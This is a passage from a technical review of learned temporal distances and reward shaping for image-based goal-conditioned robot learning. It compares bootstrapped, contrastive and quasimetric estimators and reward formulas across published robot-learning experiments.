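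Joining the routes is harder with images, because two photographs of B are never identical and the network must treat them as the same place. But if it matches pictures too loosely, it can create a false shortcut. For example, when the gripper hides the block, a picture from the near side of the wall may match one from the far side, and joining the recordings there would take the block through the wall.

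Hartikainen and colleagues failed to use a bootstrapped distance to teach a simulated hand to turn a valve, even with exact positions as input. At about the same time, two other groups got bootstrapping to work from images, both over fairly short distances.

### An embedding that follows the discount

Florensa, Degrave and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, trained an embedding whose Euclidean distances should equal the minimum number of steps between images. They began with a Q-function, which gives the value of taking a particular action a in the scene s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the only reward is 1 for arriving at the goal, and h more steps are needed after the action, the value is γʰ. They therefore gave the network this form:

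Q(s, a, g) = γ^‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(g)‖

Here φ is the encoder and f predicts the embedding of the next image. The exponent is an embedding distance, and training Q with the Bellman equation turns it into a step count. An image almost never matches a goal photograph exactly, so half of the time the researchers relabelled a trajectory with an image from at most 32 steps later as its goal. They had to rely on bootstrapping to learn distances longer than 32 steps.

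They plotted several distances during one successful run, in which a ball had to get round a wall and reached its goal after four seconds, or 40 steps. The pixel distance stayed at roughly the same noisy level until the ball was close to the goal, just as the block's pixel error stays at 8 until the block overlaps its goal. The ball's pixel distance never fell to zero, because the images never matched exactly. The learned value rose along the curve γʰ as the number of remaining steps h fell.

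The simulated tasks involved only a ball or an arm that the agent moved directly, so they don't show whether the embedding would track a block that has to be pushed. The agent also had trouble reaching goals far beyond the wall, which Florensa and colleagues attribute to insufficient exploration.

They point out that a Euclidean distance is symmetric, so the method assumes that every change can be undone equally fast. Even when this holds, a Euclidean embedding can't always match the temporal distances exactly. Four positions in a ring around a pillar, each one step from its two neighbours, are a counterexample. Opposite positions are two steps apart, so each position between them must lie at the midpoint of the line joining them. The embedding would therefore have to put the two in-between positions, one on each side of the pillar, at the same point, although they are two steps apart.

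### MBOLD: a bootstrapped distance for planning

Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, used a bootstrapped distance as a planning cost. Their method, MBOLD, learns from recordings of random movement, in their simulations 10,000 episodes of 30 steps. Such data rarely contain a direct route to anything, so regression would learn how long a randomly moving arm takes. MBOLD instead trains a Q-function on single steps:

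Q(s, a, g) ← 1 if s′ = g, otherwise γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

The maximum is over the next action a′. The distance is d = ln Q / ln γ, the number of steps left after the action. This is the rule from the small example in a different form, since the largest Q corresponds to the shortest distance.

Half of MBOLD's training goals are images from later in the same recording, so the network trains on some goals that the robot reached. If all the goals were of this kind, the network would underestimate the distance to goals that the robot did not reach. The other half are therefore "negative" goals from anywhere in the data. MBOLD chooses negatives in which the arm's joints are in nearly the same position as in the current scene, because with random images the arm's pose alone would usually show that the scenes are far apart. If the arm is in the same pose in both images but the block is on different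 sides of the wall, the network has to use the block's position to tell them apart. MBOLD needs the joint readings only to pick these pairs.

The target for a negative goal is γ times the network's best estimate from the next image, and no label marks the goal as far away. If a chain of recorded steps leads to the goal, the value spreads back along that chain. Otherwise, repeated multiplication by γ shrinks the value toward zero.

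For planning, a video prediction network predicts the images that would result from 200 action sequences at a time, each 13 steps long, and the cross-entropy method searches for the sequence whose last image has the highest Q. The distance estimates how much of the route remains after those 13 steps.

Tian and colleagues kept the planner and prediction network fixed and compared this cost with others. On every version of a simulated pushing task, it led to more successes than Euclidean distance in a VAE's latent space or a regressed step count. It also beat pixel error on the harder manipulation tasks. The margins were widest when the goal image showed the arm well away from the object, so the robot had to push the object and then withdraw.

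The comparison with regression is only limited evidence against Hartikainen and colleagues' method, because that method relies on fresh recordings and the ones in this test were fixed and random. The regression also capped every count at 10 steps to limit overestimates, so it could not distinguish between longer distances. Even so, it was competitive in some settings.

Tests on a real arm gave a clearer result for closing a drawer, but not for opening it. The networks were trained on 1,000 existing recordings, and each task had ten trials, scored only by the drawer's final position. MBOLD opened the drawer in 8 trials and closed it in 7. The same planner with pixel error opened it in 5 and never closed it. The difference for opening could be chance, but the difference for closing is unlikely to be. Tian and colleagues note that matching the arm's position in the goal image was not enough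 to close the drawer.

Emphasizing objects made MBOLD less accurate at positioning the arm. When the goal was only to move the real arm to a pictured position, MBOLD ended 14 cm away on average, compared with 6.6 cm for pixel error. In simulated tests that also required moving an object, removing negative goals from the training data raised the share of cases in which the arm reached its pictured position from 64% to 83%, but the objects ended up in the right place less often.

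The distance was also much less useful without a planner. The next table shows success rates when the robot planned with the Q-function and when it chose the single action with the highest Q.

| Simulated task | With planning | Q-function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push one object | 55.2% | 19.2% |
| Push an object among three | 44.8% | 15.6% |
| Move the arm to a position | 94.4% | 31.8% |

The discount may be one reason. MBOLD uses γ = 0.8, so Q is 0.0115 at 20 steps from the goal and 0.0092 at 21. Choosing one action at a time requires detecting differences this small, whereas outcomes 13 steps ahead can differ by many steps in their distance from the goal. Tian and colleagues similarly suspect that such rare rewards make it hard to learn how much better one action is than another. They found that longer plans helped, especially on harder tasks.

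None of these tests isolates stitching. The training data contained many short trips to many places, and Tian and colleagues did not separately test pairs of scenes that never appeared in the same recording. Part of MBOLD's lead came from the negative goals, which improved results on all the pushing tasks.

### What contrastive reinforcement learning estimates

Contrastive learning can estimate temporal distance without bootstrapping if the pairs are chosen by time. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs a scene s and the action a that followed it with a second scene g. In a positive pair, g comes from k steps later in the same recording, where k is drawn at random and each value is γ times as likely as the one before (γ < 1). In a negative pair, g is drawn at random from the whole dataset. A network gives each pair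 a score f(s, a, g) and is trained so that 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) is the probability that the pair is positive.

Let p⁺(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as the positive, and p(g) the probability of drawing it as the negative. Since both kinds of pair are equally common, the correct probability that g is a positive is p⁺/(p⁺ + p). Setting this equal to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and solving for f gives

f(s, a, g) = ln [ p⁺(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

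The best possible score is therefore the log of how much more likely the robot is to visit g after this action than g is to turn up at random. The way of choosing k gives

p⁺(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ P(sₖ = g | s, a)

If the robot always reaches g after exactly h steps and passes through it once, only one term of the sum is left, and

f(s, a, g) = −h · ln(1/γ) + c(g)

where c(g) depends on the goal but not on s or a. For any one goal, each extra step lowers the score by the same amount, so choosing the action with the highest score is the same as choosing the one with the fewest steps. Scores for different goals aren't comparable. With γ = 0.9, a goal that appears ten times as often in the data looks about 22 steps farther away.

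When trip lengths vary randomly, the score averages γᵏ instead of k. If half of the trips take 4 steps and half take 20, the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.9²⁰ is 0.39, about the same as for a trip that always takes 9 steps, while regression would give 12 steps. Trips that never arrive count as zero. If the block falls off the edge of the table nine times out of ten and otherwise reaches its goal in one step, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, about the same as for a trip that always takes 23 steps. A safe route of two steps scores much higher, although regression on successful trips would rank the risky route first.

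### Why the ratio need not join routes

In the two recordings from the start of this section, E never appears after A. The pair can occur only as a negative, so the best score for it is minus infinity. More data would help only if the robot sometimes went from A through B to E. If it chose at random between C and E each time it reached B, half of its trips from A would get to E, and the average would be 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. That corresponds to 8.6 steps, although the robot could make the trip in two. The ratio depends on how the robot behaved during the recordings, so it has the same limitation as regression.

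Like Hartikainen and colleagues, Eysenbach and colleagues deal with this by making new recordings as the policy improves. Their method did better than imitation and an actor-critic algorithm with relabelling on three of the more difficult simulated tasks with images. It succeeded less than half the time at pushing an object with a robot arm and at moving one between bins, but none of the alternatives made any progress on these two tasks. They also tested C-learning, an earlier method that learns a similar classifier by bootstrapping. C-learning did better than their method on three tasks and worse on others, so these experiments don't favour either way of learning. A combination of the two was consistently among the best methods.

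A network may also join routes that its training pairs don't. The steps from A to B and from D to B lead to the same place, so the network may give them similar embeddings. Since the step from D scores highly with E, the step from A might then do so too. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, report that methods without bootstrapping can stitch, and suggest that larger networks may provide much of the benefit expected from bootstrapping. But the contrastive loss doesn't guarantee stitching.

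### Building the join into the network

Myers and colleagues turn the contrastive score into a proper distance by subtracting it from the goal's score with itself. The frequency p(g) then cancels, which leaves

d(s, g) = ln [ p⁺(g | g) / p⁺(g | s) ]

If a trip is certain to take h steps, this distance is h · ln(1/γ), so dividing by ln(1/γ) gives the number of steps. The distance from a goal to itself is now zero, which the raw score did not guarantee.

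They fit this distance with a network whose design enforces the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. The distance from A to E then can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to E. If the robot left B for C and E equally often, the distance is 1 step from A to B and 7.6 steps from B to E, so the learned distance from A to E can be at most 8.6 steps, even though A and E never occurred together. In a small two-dimensional navigation test that used positions instead of images and required combining recordings, this method reached about 80% of goals, against about 50% for the best alternative. One of the alternatives used the same contrastive features without the triangle inequality.

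The remaining 6.6 steps come from the robot's random choice at B. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* removes them with a method called temporal metric distillation (TMD), which also measures distances to and from a scene paired with an action. TMD sets to zero the distance from a scene to the same scene paired with any action, because the robot is free to choose its action. The route from A to E then takes one step to B, zero steps to choose the right action, and one step to E, for a total of 2. A further training loss keeps the distances consistent from one step to the next. With exact distances and data covering every scene and action, the method provably learns the best achievable distances, even when chance is involved.

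### Which estimator works from images?

The same work tested several estimators on simulated tasks from OGBench, a set of benchmarks for learning from fixed recordings how to reach goals. In the mazes, the agent is a four-legged robot. The imitation policy copies recorded actions and does not learn a distance.

| Task from images | TMD | Contrastive with triangle inequality | Contrastive only | Bootstrapped value | Imitation |
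|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, stitching | 26.6% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 0.8% | 23.6% |
| Maze with random teleports, stitching | 38.5% | 36.0% | 31.7% | 1.4% | 31.8% |
| Giant maze | 40.1% | 37.3% | 47.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Three cubes, noisy recordings | 17.7% | 16.1% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.2% |

In the mazes, the bootstrapped value function almost always failed, whereas contrastive estimates worked at least some of the time. This fits the worry that errors build up over long routes. MBOLD succeeded with bootstrapping, but its episodes lasted only 30 steps and a planner handled part of the task. In the large maze, the triangle inequality alone didn't improve on the contrastive score, while TMD more than doubled it. But imitation came within three percentage points of TMD there, so the result is weak evidence that a good distance made stitching possible. With the cubes, all five methods did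 about equally badly.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, combine bootstrapping with longer stretches of recorded data. Their method, MQE, picks a scene w that came k steps after s in the same recording and trains the distance with the target

e^−d((s, a), g) ← γᵏ · e^−d(w, g)

With k = 1 this is ordinary bootstrapping. If k averages 20, information about a goal 100 steps away arrives after about five updates instead of 100, so errors have fewer chances to build up. But the recorded k steps may include a detour, and MQE relies on the triangle inequality and free choice of actions to correct for that. MQE mixes single steps with longer jumps of varying length. In a test with a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, using positions instead of images, this mixture succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, compared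 with 1.7% for fixed jumps of 50 steps and 0% for single steps alone.

Zheng and colleagues also trained MQE on BridgeData, a collection of recordings of real robots in which each trajectory shows one simple task, such as putting a banana on a plate. They then gave the robot a single goal image that required several tasks in a row. A bootstrapped method was competitive when there was only one task, but its progress fell as the number of tasks grew, while MQE's stayed relatively high. Only MQE and TRA, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, ever completed the two hardest goals, which were to put four objects in place, and to open a drawer and put a mushroom inside.

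No recording contained such a sequence, so this is the most direct evidence that a real robot can stitch from images. But the experiment tested a whole system, and MQE's policy also learned partly by imitating the recorded actions. In OGBench's simulated manipulation tasks with images, MQE did worse than HIQL, an older method that splits a long task into subgoals.

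## How should a distance be turned into a reward?

A designer has to choose a formula that converts the distance to the goal into a reward at each step. With the wrong formula, an agent may never finish its task, even if the distance is an exact count of the steps left.

Suppose an arm starts four steps from its goal. An episode ends when the arm reaches the goal or after 100 steps. The table shows the total undiscounted reward for three behaviors. In the formulas, d is the distance before a step and d′ is the distance after it.

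| Reward for one step | Go straight to the goal | Move back and forth between 4 and 3 | Stop at distance 1 and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative distance, −d′ | −6 | −350 | −103 |
| Reduction in distance, d − d′ | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Reduction, but never less than 0 | 4 | 50 | 3 |
| Threshold, 1 if d′ is below 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity, 1/(1 + d′) | 2.1 | 22.5 | 49.6 |

The arm earns the most by reaching the goal when the reward is the negative distance, the full reduction in distance or a threshold on distance. If the designer rewards only decreases in distance, the arm earns 1 each time it moves from 4 to 3 and loses nothing when it moves back, so in an endless episode it could earn unlimited reward by going back and forth. The full reduction also counts increases, so it subtracts 1 for the move back and the two moves cancel. Errors in a learned distance make rewarding only decreases worse.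 If the estimate for a motionless scene flickers between 3 and 4, the arm earns 1 each time the estimate drops, even though it is standing still.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the best-known case, which Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998. Their agent, learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, received extra reward for progress. It learned to ride in circles and collect that reward instead of reaching the goal.

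### Hovering and ending early

A similarity score can reward an arm for not finishing, even though the score is highest at the goal. An arm that hovers at distance 1, where the score is 0.5, earns 50 over 100 steps, while finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. Discounting only helps if it is severe, because hovering forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 for any γ above 0.5. A bonus for finishing can also help, but with γ = 0.99 the final reward must exceed 50 before finishing at once is better than waiting. Without a discount, no bonus is enough, because the arm can hover for 99 steps and still collect the bonus by finishing on the last one.

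Letting the episode continue after success is simpler, so that 100 steps at the goal give a total reward of 100. The designer can also use the similarity as a reward only once, at the end of the episode, as Warde-Farley and colleagues did with DISCERN.

The negative distance has the opposite problem. Every step spent away from the goal gives a negative reward, so the agent may look for a way to end the episode early. In the example, going straight to the goal gives a total reward of −6. If the arm could knock the block off the table on its first step, and this ended the episode at a distance of 5, the total for failing would be −5, which is better. Adding 10 to every reward would remove this incentive, but then the total would be 34 for finishing and 897 for waiting at distance 1. Adding a constant makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, so the designer has to choose the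 sign of the reward and the rule for ending episodes together.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of extra reward that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, keeps the task's own reward and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can be any fixed function of the state. Over three steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

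[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel. After N steps, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. The best value that the agent can get from taking action a in state s becomes

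Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the task reward, no other extra reward that depends only on single steps preserves the best action in every environment.

For a distance, the natural potential is Φ = −d, which gives F = d − γd′. The block against the wall rests 6 cm from its goal, the detour keeps it at 12 cm for ten steps, and with γ = 0.9 the negative distance favoured leaving it there. With shaping, leaving it there earns 6 − 5.4 = 0.6 at every step, for a discounted sum of 6. The detour earns 6 − 10.8 = −4.8 on the first step, 1.2 on each of the next nine and 12 on the last, and its discounted sum is also 6. Since the two sums are equal, a task reward of 1 for success, worth 0.35 after discounting, is enough to make the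 detour the better choice.

The γ in the formula matters. If the designer uses the plain reduction d − d′ but the learner still discounts its rewards, leaving the block earns 0. The detour earns −6 at the start and 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 at the end, a total of −1.8, and the task reward is too small to make up the difference. In general, the discounted sum of plain reductions is

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

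The sum in the second bracket is the total distance that the negative-distance reward penalizes, so the plain reduction favours the same policies as the negative distance unless episodes can end before reaching the goal.

A good potential makes the best action easier to find. If the task reward is −1 per step, there is no discount and d is the true number of steps left, then with Φ = −d a step toward the goal earns −1 + 1 = 0, standing still earns −1 and a step away earns −2. The agent can recognize the right action from a single step instead of waiting for the end of the episode. Bahrpeyma notes that for a learner that keeps its values in a table, this kind of shaping is equivalent to starting the values at Φ instead of zero. A poor potential is therefore a poor first guess, which may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy.

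This guarantee requires a task reward. Without one, both policies in the wall example earn 6, so the agent gains nothing by moving the block.

### What happens when an episode stops

Most robot training uses episodes that end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't shrink to zero. Because the agent's actions determine the state where the episode ends, this term can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an episode can end with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, shaping makes these endings worth 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending with no task reward.

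His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when it runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero would not be enough, because the states just before the two endings could have equally misleading potentials.

With a distance as the potential, the goal already has a potential of zero, so only failed attempts need the correction. Without a discount, an arm that starts at distance 4 would collect 4 in shaping rewards if it reached the goal, but only 1 if it ran out of time at distance 3. The correction treats the remaining distance as zero on the final step, so the arm collects 4 either way and only the task reward differs between success and failure.

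Some designers give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves nonzero potentials at the end of episodes because they can affect learning speed more strongly. In the undiscounted case, this adds a reward for finishing closer to the goal, which may be acceptable if the distance is good.

A learned distance can also change while the agent is using it, because its network often keeps training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the potential of s when the agent left it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrived. Replaying stored steps can break this pairing. Suppose a network once gave a scene a distance of 4 and now gives it 6. If the program updates only the arrival term, every stored step in which the scene stayed the same gets a reward of 4 − 6 = −2, and no later step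 cancels it. Updating both terms avoids this problem, but the agent's rewards still shift whenever the network changes, and the theorem does not cover how this affects learning.

### Choosing a threshold

If the task reward is 1 whenever the embedding distance is below a threshold ε, the designer has to choose ε even though embedding distances have no natural unit such as centimetres.

Davchev and colleagues set ε from demonstrations. They measured how far the embedding moved over m time steps of a demonstration, and took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances:

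ε = μ + kσ

where k is a constant. If the embedding typically moves by 0.20 in ten steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then k = 1 gives a threshold of 0.25. Their simulated robots took ten actions per second, so with m = 10, a state counts as reaching the goal if it is about as close as one second of ordinary movement. They used m = 5 for the two hardest tasks, aligning two cable ends and plugging one into the other.

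Demonstrations slow down at delicate stages, where neighbouring embeddings almost coincide. With a window of m = 1, these stages lower the average distance and make the threshold so tight that it rejects states that should count. This noticeably hurt learning in a test on the alignment task. Too long a window also slowed learning, because the loose threshold rewarded too many wrong states.

Camera noise sets a lower limit on the threshold. If noise alone puts two pictures of the same scene 0.1 apart, a threshold of 0.05 will almost never give a reward, even at the goal. A threshold can also be too loose. A block resting against the wall 6 cm from its goal would pass the 7 cm tolerance that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for pushing. Potential-based shaping cannot correct a loose threshold, because it preserves the best policy for whatever the threshold rewards. The episode should also end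 when the agent reaches the threshold, or the reward should continue for as long as the agent stays within it. If the agent instead gets 1 each time it crosses the threshold, it can collect more reward by leaving and returning.

Even a well-chosen threshold may not fit every stage of a task. As Davchev and colleagues point out, a plug can be within ε of its target and still not be in the socket. They therefore used the threshold only to score relabelled goals, and used the simulator to check whether an attempt had succeeded. Their encoders received measurements of the state instead of images, so the test doesn't show how well the rule works with camera noise.

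### Predicted progress as a potential

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, apply potential-based shaping to a progress model, a network that scores how far a task has advanced. The network receives the first, current and goal images, and learns from videos of experts without recorded actions. If the goal comes 50 frames after the start, the correct score for frame 20 is 0.4. The network predicts a bell curve over possible scores, and its mean serves as the potential:

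r = γΦ(oₜ) − Φ(oₜ₋₁)

where oₜ is the image at step t. A second training loss pulls the scores for the agent's own images toward zero, with high uncertainty, to prevent confident scores for unfamiliar scenes.

Tan and colleagues state that this reward guarantees an unchanged optimal policy, but their training procedure shows no task reward beside it, so there is no original policy to preserve. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the agent a return of γᴺΦ(o_N) − Φ(o₀). The agent can influence the predicted progress at the end, Φ(o_N), which Grześ sets to zero. The cancellation still prevents the agent from collecting unlimited reward by moving back and forth, but it does not protect against a final scene that the network wrongly scores as finished.

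On three simulated tasks, ProgAgent succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at pressing a button, 73.5% at opening a door and 72.6% at closing a window. Rank2Reward, which learns a reward from the order of video frames, reached 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7%. ProgAgent also has mechanisms that stop it from forgetting earlier tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A model-based agent designed for learning tasks in sequence came within about four percentage points of ProgAgent on every task. Tan and colleagues tested versions without the second loss or without the memory mechanisms, but none that used the progress score directly as the reward. They claim success on real robots in the abstract, but list transfer to physical robots as an open challenge in the limitations.

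### Tests that change only the conversion

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon et al., 2023) compares ordinary shaping rewards with potential-based ones on a humanoid robot, a comparison missing from *ProgAgent*, though it doesn't use goal images. The potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to scaling and therefore easier to tune. The cancellation may explain this, because a potential made ten times larger still adds the same amount to every policy's return if the conditions on termination hold, whereas an ordinary shaping reward made ten times larger can outweigh the task.

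In the closest comparison for images, Hartikainen and colleagues' agent learned to turn a simulated valve when trained on summed distances, but not when trained to minimize distance greedily.

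## Which distance does best when only the distance is changed?

Most comparisons between distances also change the encoder, the training data or the learning algorithm. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) came closer to changing only the distance. They trained their agent, LEXA, in simulation with two rewards, one based on embedding similarity and the other on a learned step count.

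### One agent with two rewards

LEXA learns a world model from camera images and uses it to train two policies, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer learns to find unfamiliar scenes. Several small networks predict the world model's next state, and the explorer's reward is the variance of their predictions, which tends to be high where the agent has little experience. The achiever practises reaching goal images drawn from everything the robot has seen. Both policies learn from imagined trajectories, which the world model generates without moving the robot. The robot also runs both policies in the environment, in equal proportion, to collect new data.

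The achiever's first possible reward is the cosine similarity between the world model's state s for the current scene and its state s_g for the goal:

r = (s · s_g) / (‖s‖ ‖s_g‖)

The second reward is the negative of a learned temporal distance. A network takes the embeddings of two scenes k steps apart in the same imagined trajectory and learns to predict k/H, where H is the trajectory's length. This is DDL's step-count regression applied to imagined trajectories, so the network always has plenty of data from the latest policy.

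An imagined trajectory never contains two scenes more than H steps apart. To cover distant goals, Mendonca and colleagues also trained the network on some pairs of images from different trajectories, called negative samples, and labelled them with the maximum distance of 1. This label can be wrong, because two trajectories may pass through nearly the same scene. It also makes the reward flat far from the goal. If H were 15, a block 30 steps from its goal and one 300 steps away would both get a distance of about 1, and the achiever's value function would have to learn which block is closer.

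Without the negative samples, the agent learned to handle blocks more slowly and did worse on the hardest tasks. Fitting the distance to stored real data instead of imagined trajectories lowered success slightly. Removing the separate explorer reduced performance more than either change, because the agent then never discovered the more interesting tasks.

### Objects favour step counts and poses favour cosine similarity

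The tests covered four simulated environments. In the kitchen, a robot arm had to move things such as a kettle, a cabinet door and a light switch. In the bins, an arm had to reach for, push or place up to two blocks. The other two contained only a robot, which had four legs in one (the quadruped) and two in the other (the walker). The robot had to match a pose shown in a picture. The table also includes a version of DDL that used the same world model and policy learning but had no separate explorer.

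| Environment | LEXA, temporal distance | LEXA, cosine similarity | DDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 37.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Blocks in bins | 69.4% | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Quadruped poses | 31.4% | 56.1% | 22.5% |
| Walker poses | 36.7% | 73.1% | 40.0% |

Mendonca and colleagues attribute the split to what the robot controls directly. Cosine similarity compares whole scenes, which works well when only the robot's body has to change. When objects have to change too, the policy neglects them because it can raise similarity most easily by matching the arm's pose. A distance counted in steps gives little weight to a difference in the arm's pose when the arm can correct it quickly.

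The averages fit this account in all four environments, but the results for individual goals complicate it. At the best point in training, the agent with the cosine reward did about as well as the agent with the temporal distance on the five bin goals that involved at most one block. It placed a single block successfully every time, compared with 89% for the temporal distance. Its lower average came from the three goals with two blocks, where it succeeded in 50%, 0% and 0% of attempts, against 94%, 44% and 33% for the temporal distance. So the cosine reward did not make the agent ignore objects altogether. It may have failed more often with two blocks because, once the arm and one block match the picture, the arm has to move away to fetch the second block, which lowers the similarity for a while.

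The account also doesn't fully explain the pose results. It gives a reason why cosine similarity works there, but not why the step count does only about half as well. The paper points out that the agent has to learn the temporal distance from scratch, which slows training, but the gap was still there at the end. Regression error may be another cause, since a robot can correct a slightly misplaced leg in a step or two, and a network that predicts step counts could easily be wrong by that much. The experiments did not test this.

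The results also depend on how success was scored. In the kitchen and block-moving tasks, success depended on where the objects ended up, not on the arm's final pose. In the pose tasks, it depended on the joint with the largest error. Each reward therefore did better on tasks where it gave weight to what was scored. This scoring is fair if the person just wants the block moved, but if they also cared about the arm's final pose, the temporal distance would probably lose some of its lead.

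Even this experiment changed slightly more than the distance. The cosine reward compared states that included the world model's memory of earlier frames, while the temporal distance used embeddings intended to leave that memory out. Half of the real data came from the achiever's own attempts, so a better reward also produced more useful data. Each result is an average over three training runs. But the largest gaps, in the kitchen and for the walker, are too wide for these details to matter much.

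The DDL column shows that success also depends heavily on exploration. DDL learned a temporal distance too, but it solved nothing in the kitchen, and in the bins it did worse than LEXA with the less suitable cosine reward. One possible cause is that DDL fitted its distance to stored data, but LEXA lost little from doing the same. A likelier cause is that DDL seldom came across the harder tasks. For the walker's poses, where there was less to discover, DDL did about as well as LEXA with the temporal distance. In the kitchen, exploration was necessary but not sufficient, since LEXA's success rate with the same explorer was 6.0% with one reward and 37.5% with the other.

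### Planners that compare embeddings

LEXA uses its distance to train a policy. Several newer systems use a plain embedding distance as a planning cost instead.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its embeddings from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that it leaves unchanged. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and produces a vector for each one. A second network learns from recorded trajectories how actions change these vectors, and the planner minimizes the mean squared difference between the last predicted set of vectors and the goal's. A vector for each patch preserves more information about where things are than a single vector for the whole scene. But averaging over patches gives more weight to whatever fills more of the picture, as the pixel sum does.

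Zhou and colleagues tested the planner in six simulated environments, including mazes, a block to push, a rope, and loose particles to gather into a square. They report an average improvement of 45% over earlier world models on the hardest tasks. Those models also differed in how they represented and predicted scenes, so the gain can't be credited to the distance.

LeWorldModel learns its encoder and predictor together, by minimizing

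L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λR

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted embedding of the next image and zₜ₊₁ the actual one. The first term alone would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same embedding. The second term, R, prevents this by penalizing embeddings whose distribution differs from a standard bell curve with equal spread in every direction. Neither term requires scenes that are many steps apart to have distant embeddings.

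### What plain distance achieved on real arms

The best evidence that plain embedding distance can control a real robot comes from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, froze it, and then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The planner chooses actions that minimize the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and goal embeddings. They tested the planner on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The table compares it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions.

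| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The pick-and-place results depended on intermediate goal images. The robot received three goal images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. On a fixed schedule, it switched to the second image after 4 steps and to the third after another 10. The distance therefore only had to guide the arm over short stretches, and the person who chose the images had already worked out the order of events. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the task would require longer planning without the intermediate images.

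They also plotted the cost of different movements for one reaching task. The correct movement was 10 cm to one side, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm. This error does little harm if the robot plans again after every action, because the direction is right and the next movement can cover the remaining distance. The plot covered only arm movements, so it doesn't show whether the cost would be as smooth for an object the arm had yet to pick up.

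Another test changed the world model but kept the same kind of distance. The planner used Cosmos, a model that generates video, and measured distance between Cosmos's own embeddings. It reached the pictured position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task, whereas with V-JEPA 2 it completed the task in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box in the same laboratory. Cosmos was so slow that the planner could try only a tenth as many action sequences, and it still needed four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. The difference in success comes from some mixture of the embeddings, the predictions and the size of the search. The paper did not compare plain embedding distance with a learned step count, so it shows only that plain distance can be enough for short stages.

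### Replacing the distance in the two-room task

The two-room task makes it easier to separate the effect of the distance from that of the world model. A dot must move from a random position in one room to a target in the other, through a single door in the wall between them. Maes and colleagues trained several world models on 10,000 recordings in which a simple program steered the dot to the door and then to its target. They considered this their simplest environment, yet LeWorldModel did worse here than two other world models, including DINO-WM.

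Its embedding did contain the dot's position, which a linear formula could recover with a correlation of 0.996. Maes and colleagues suggest that forcing the embeddings of such simple scenes to follow a bell curve with many dimensions may have distorted their structure. They also mention the predictor and the planning procedure as possible causes.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate prediction is not enough to make embedding distance a good guide. Suppose goal A differs from the current scene by 1 in the first coordinate of the embedding, and goal B by 2 in the second. If the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the predictor adjusts for this, the predictions are as accurate as before, but A is now farther away than B. LeWorldModel's second loss term discourages this change because it requires equal spread in every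 direction, but it doesn't make distances depend on the number of steps.

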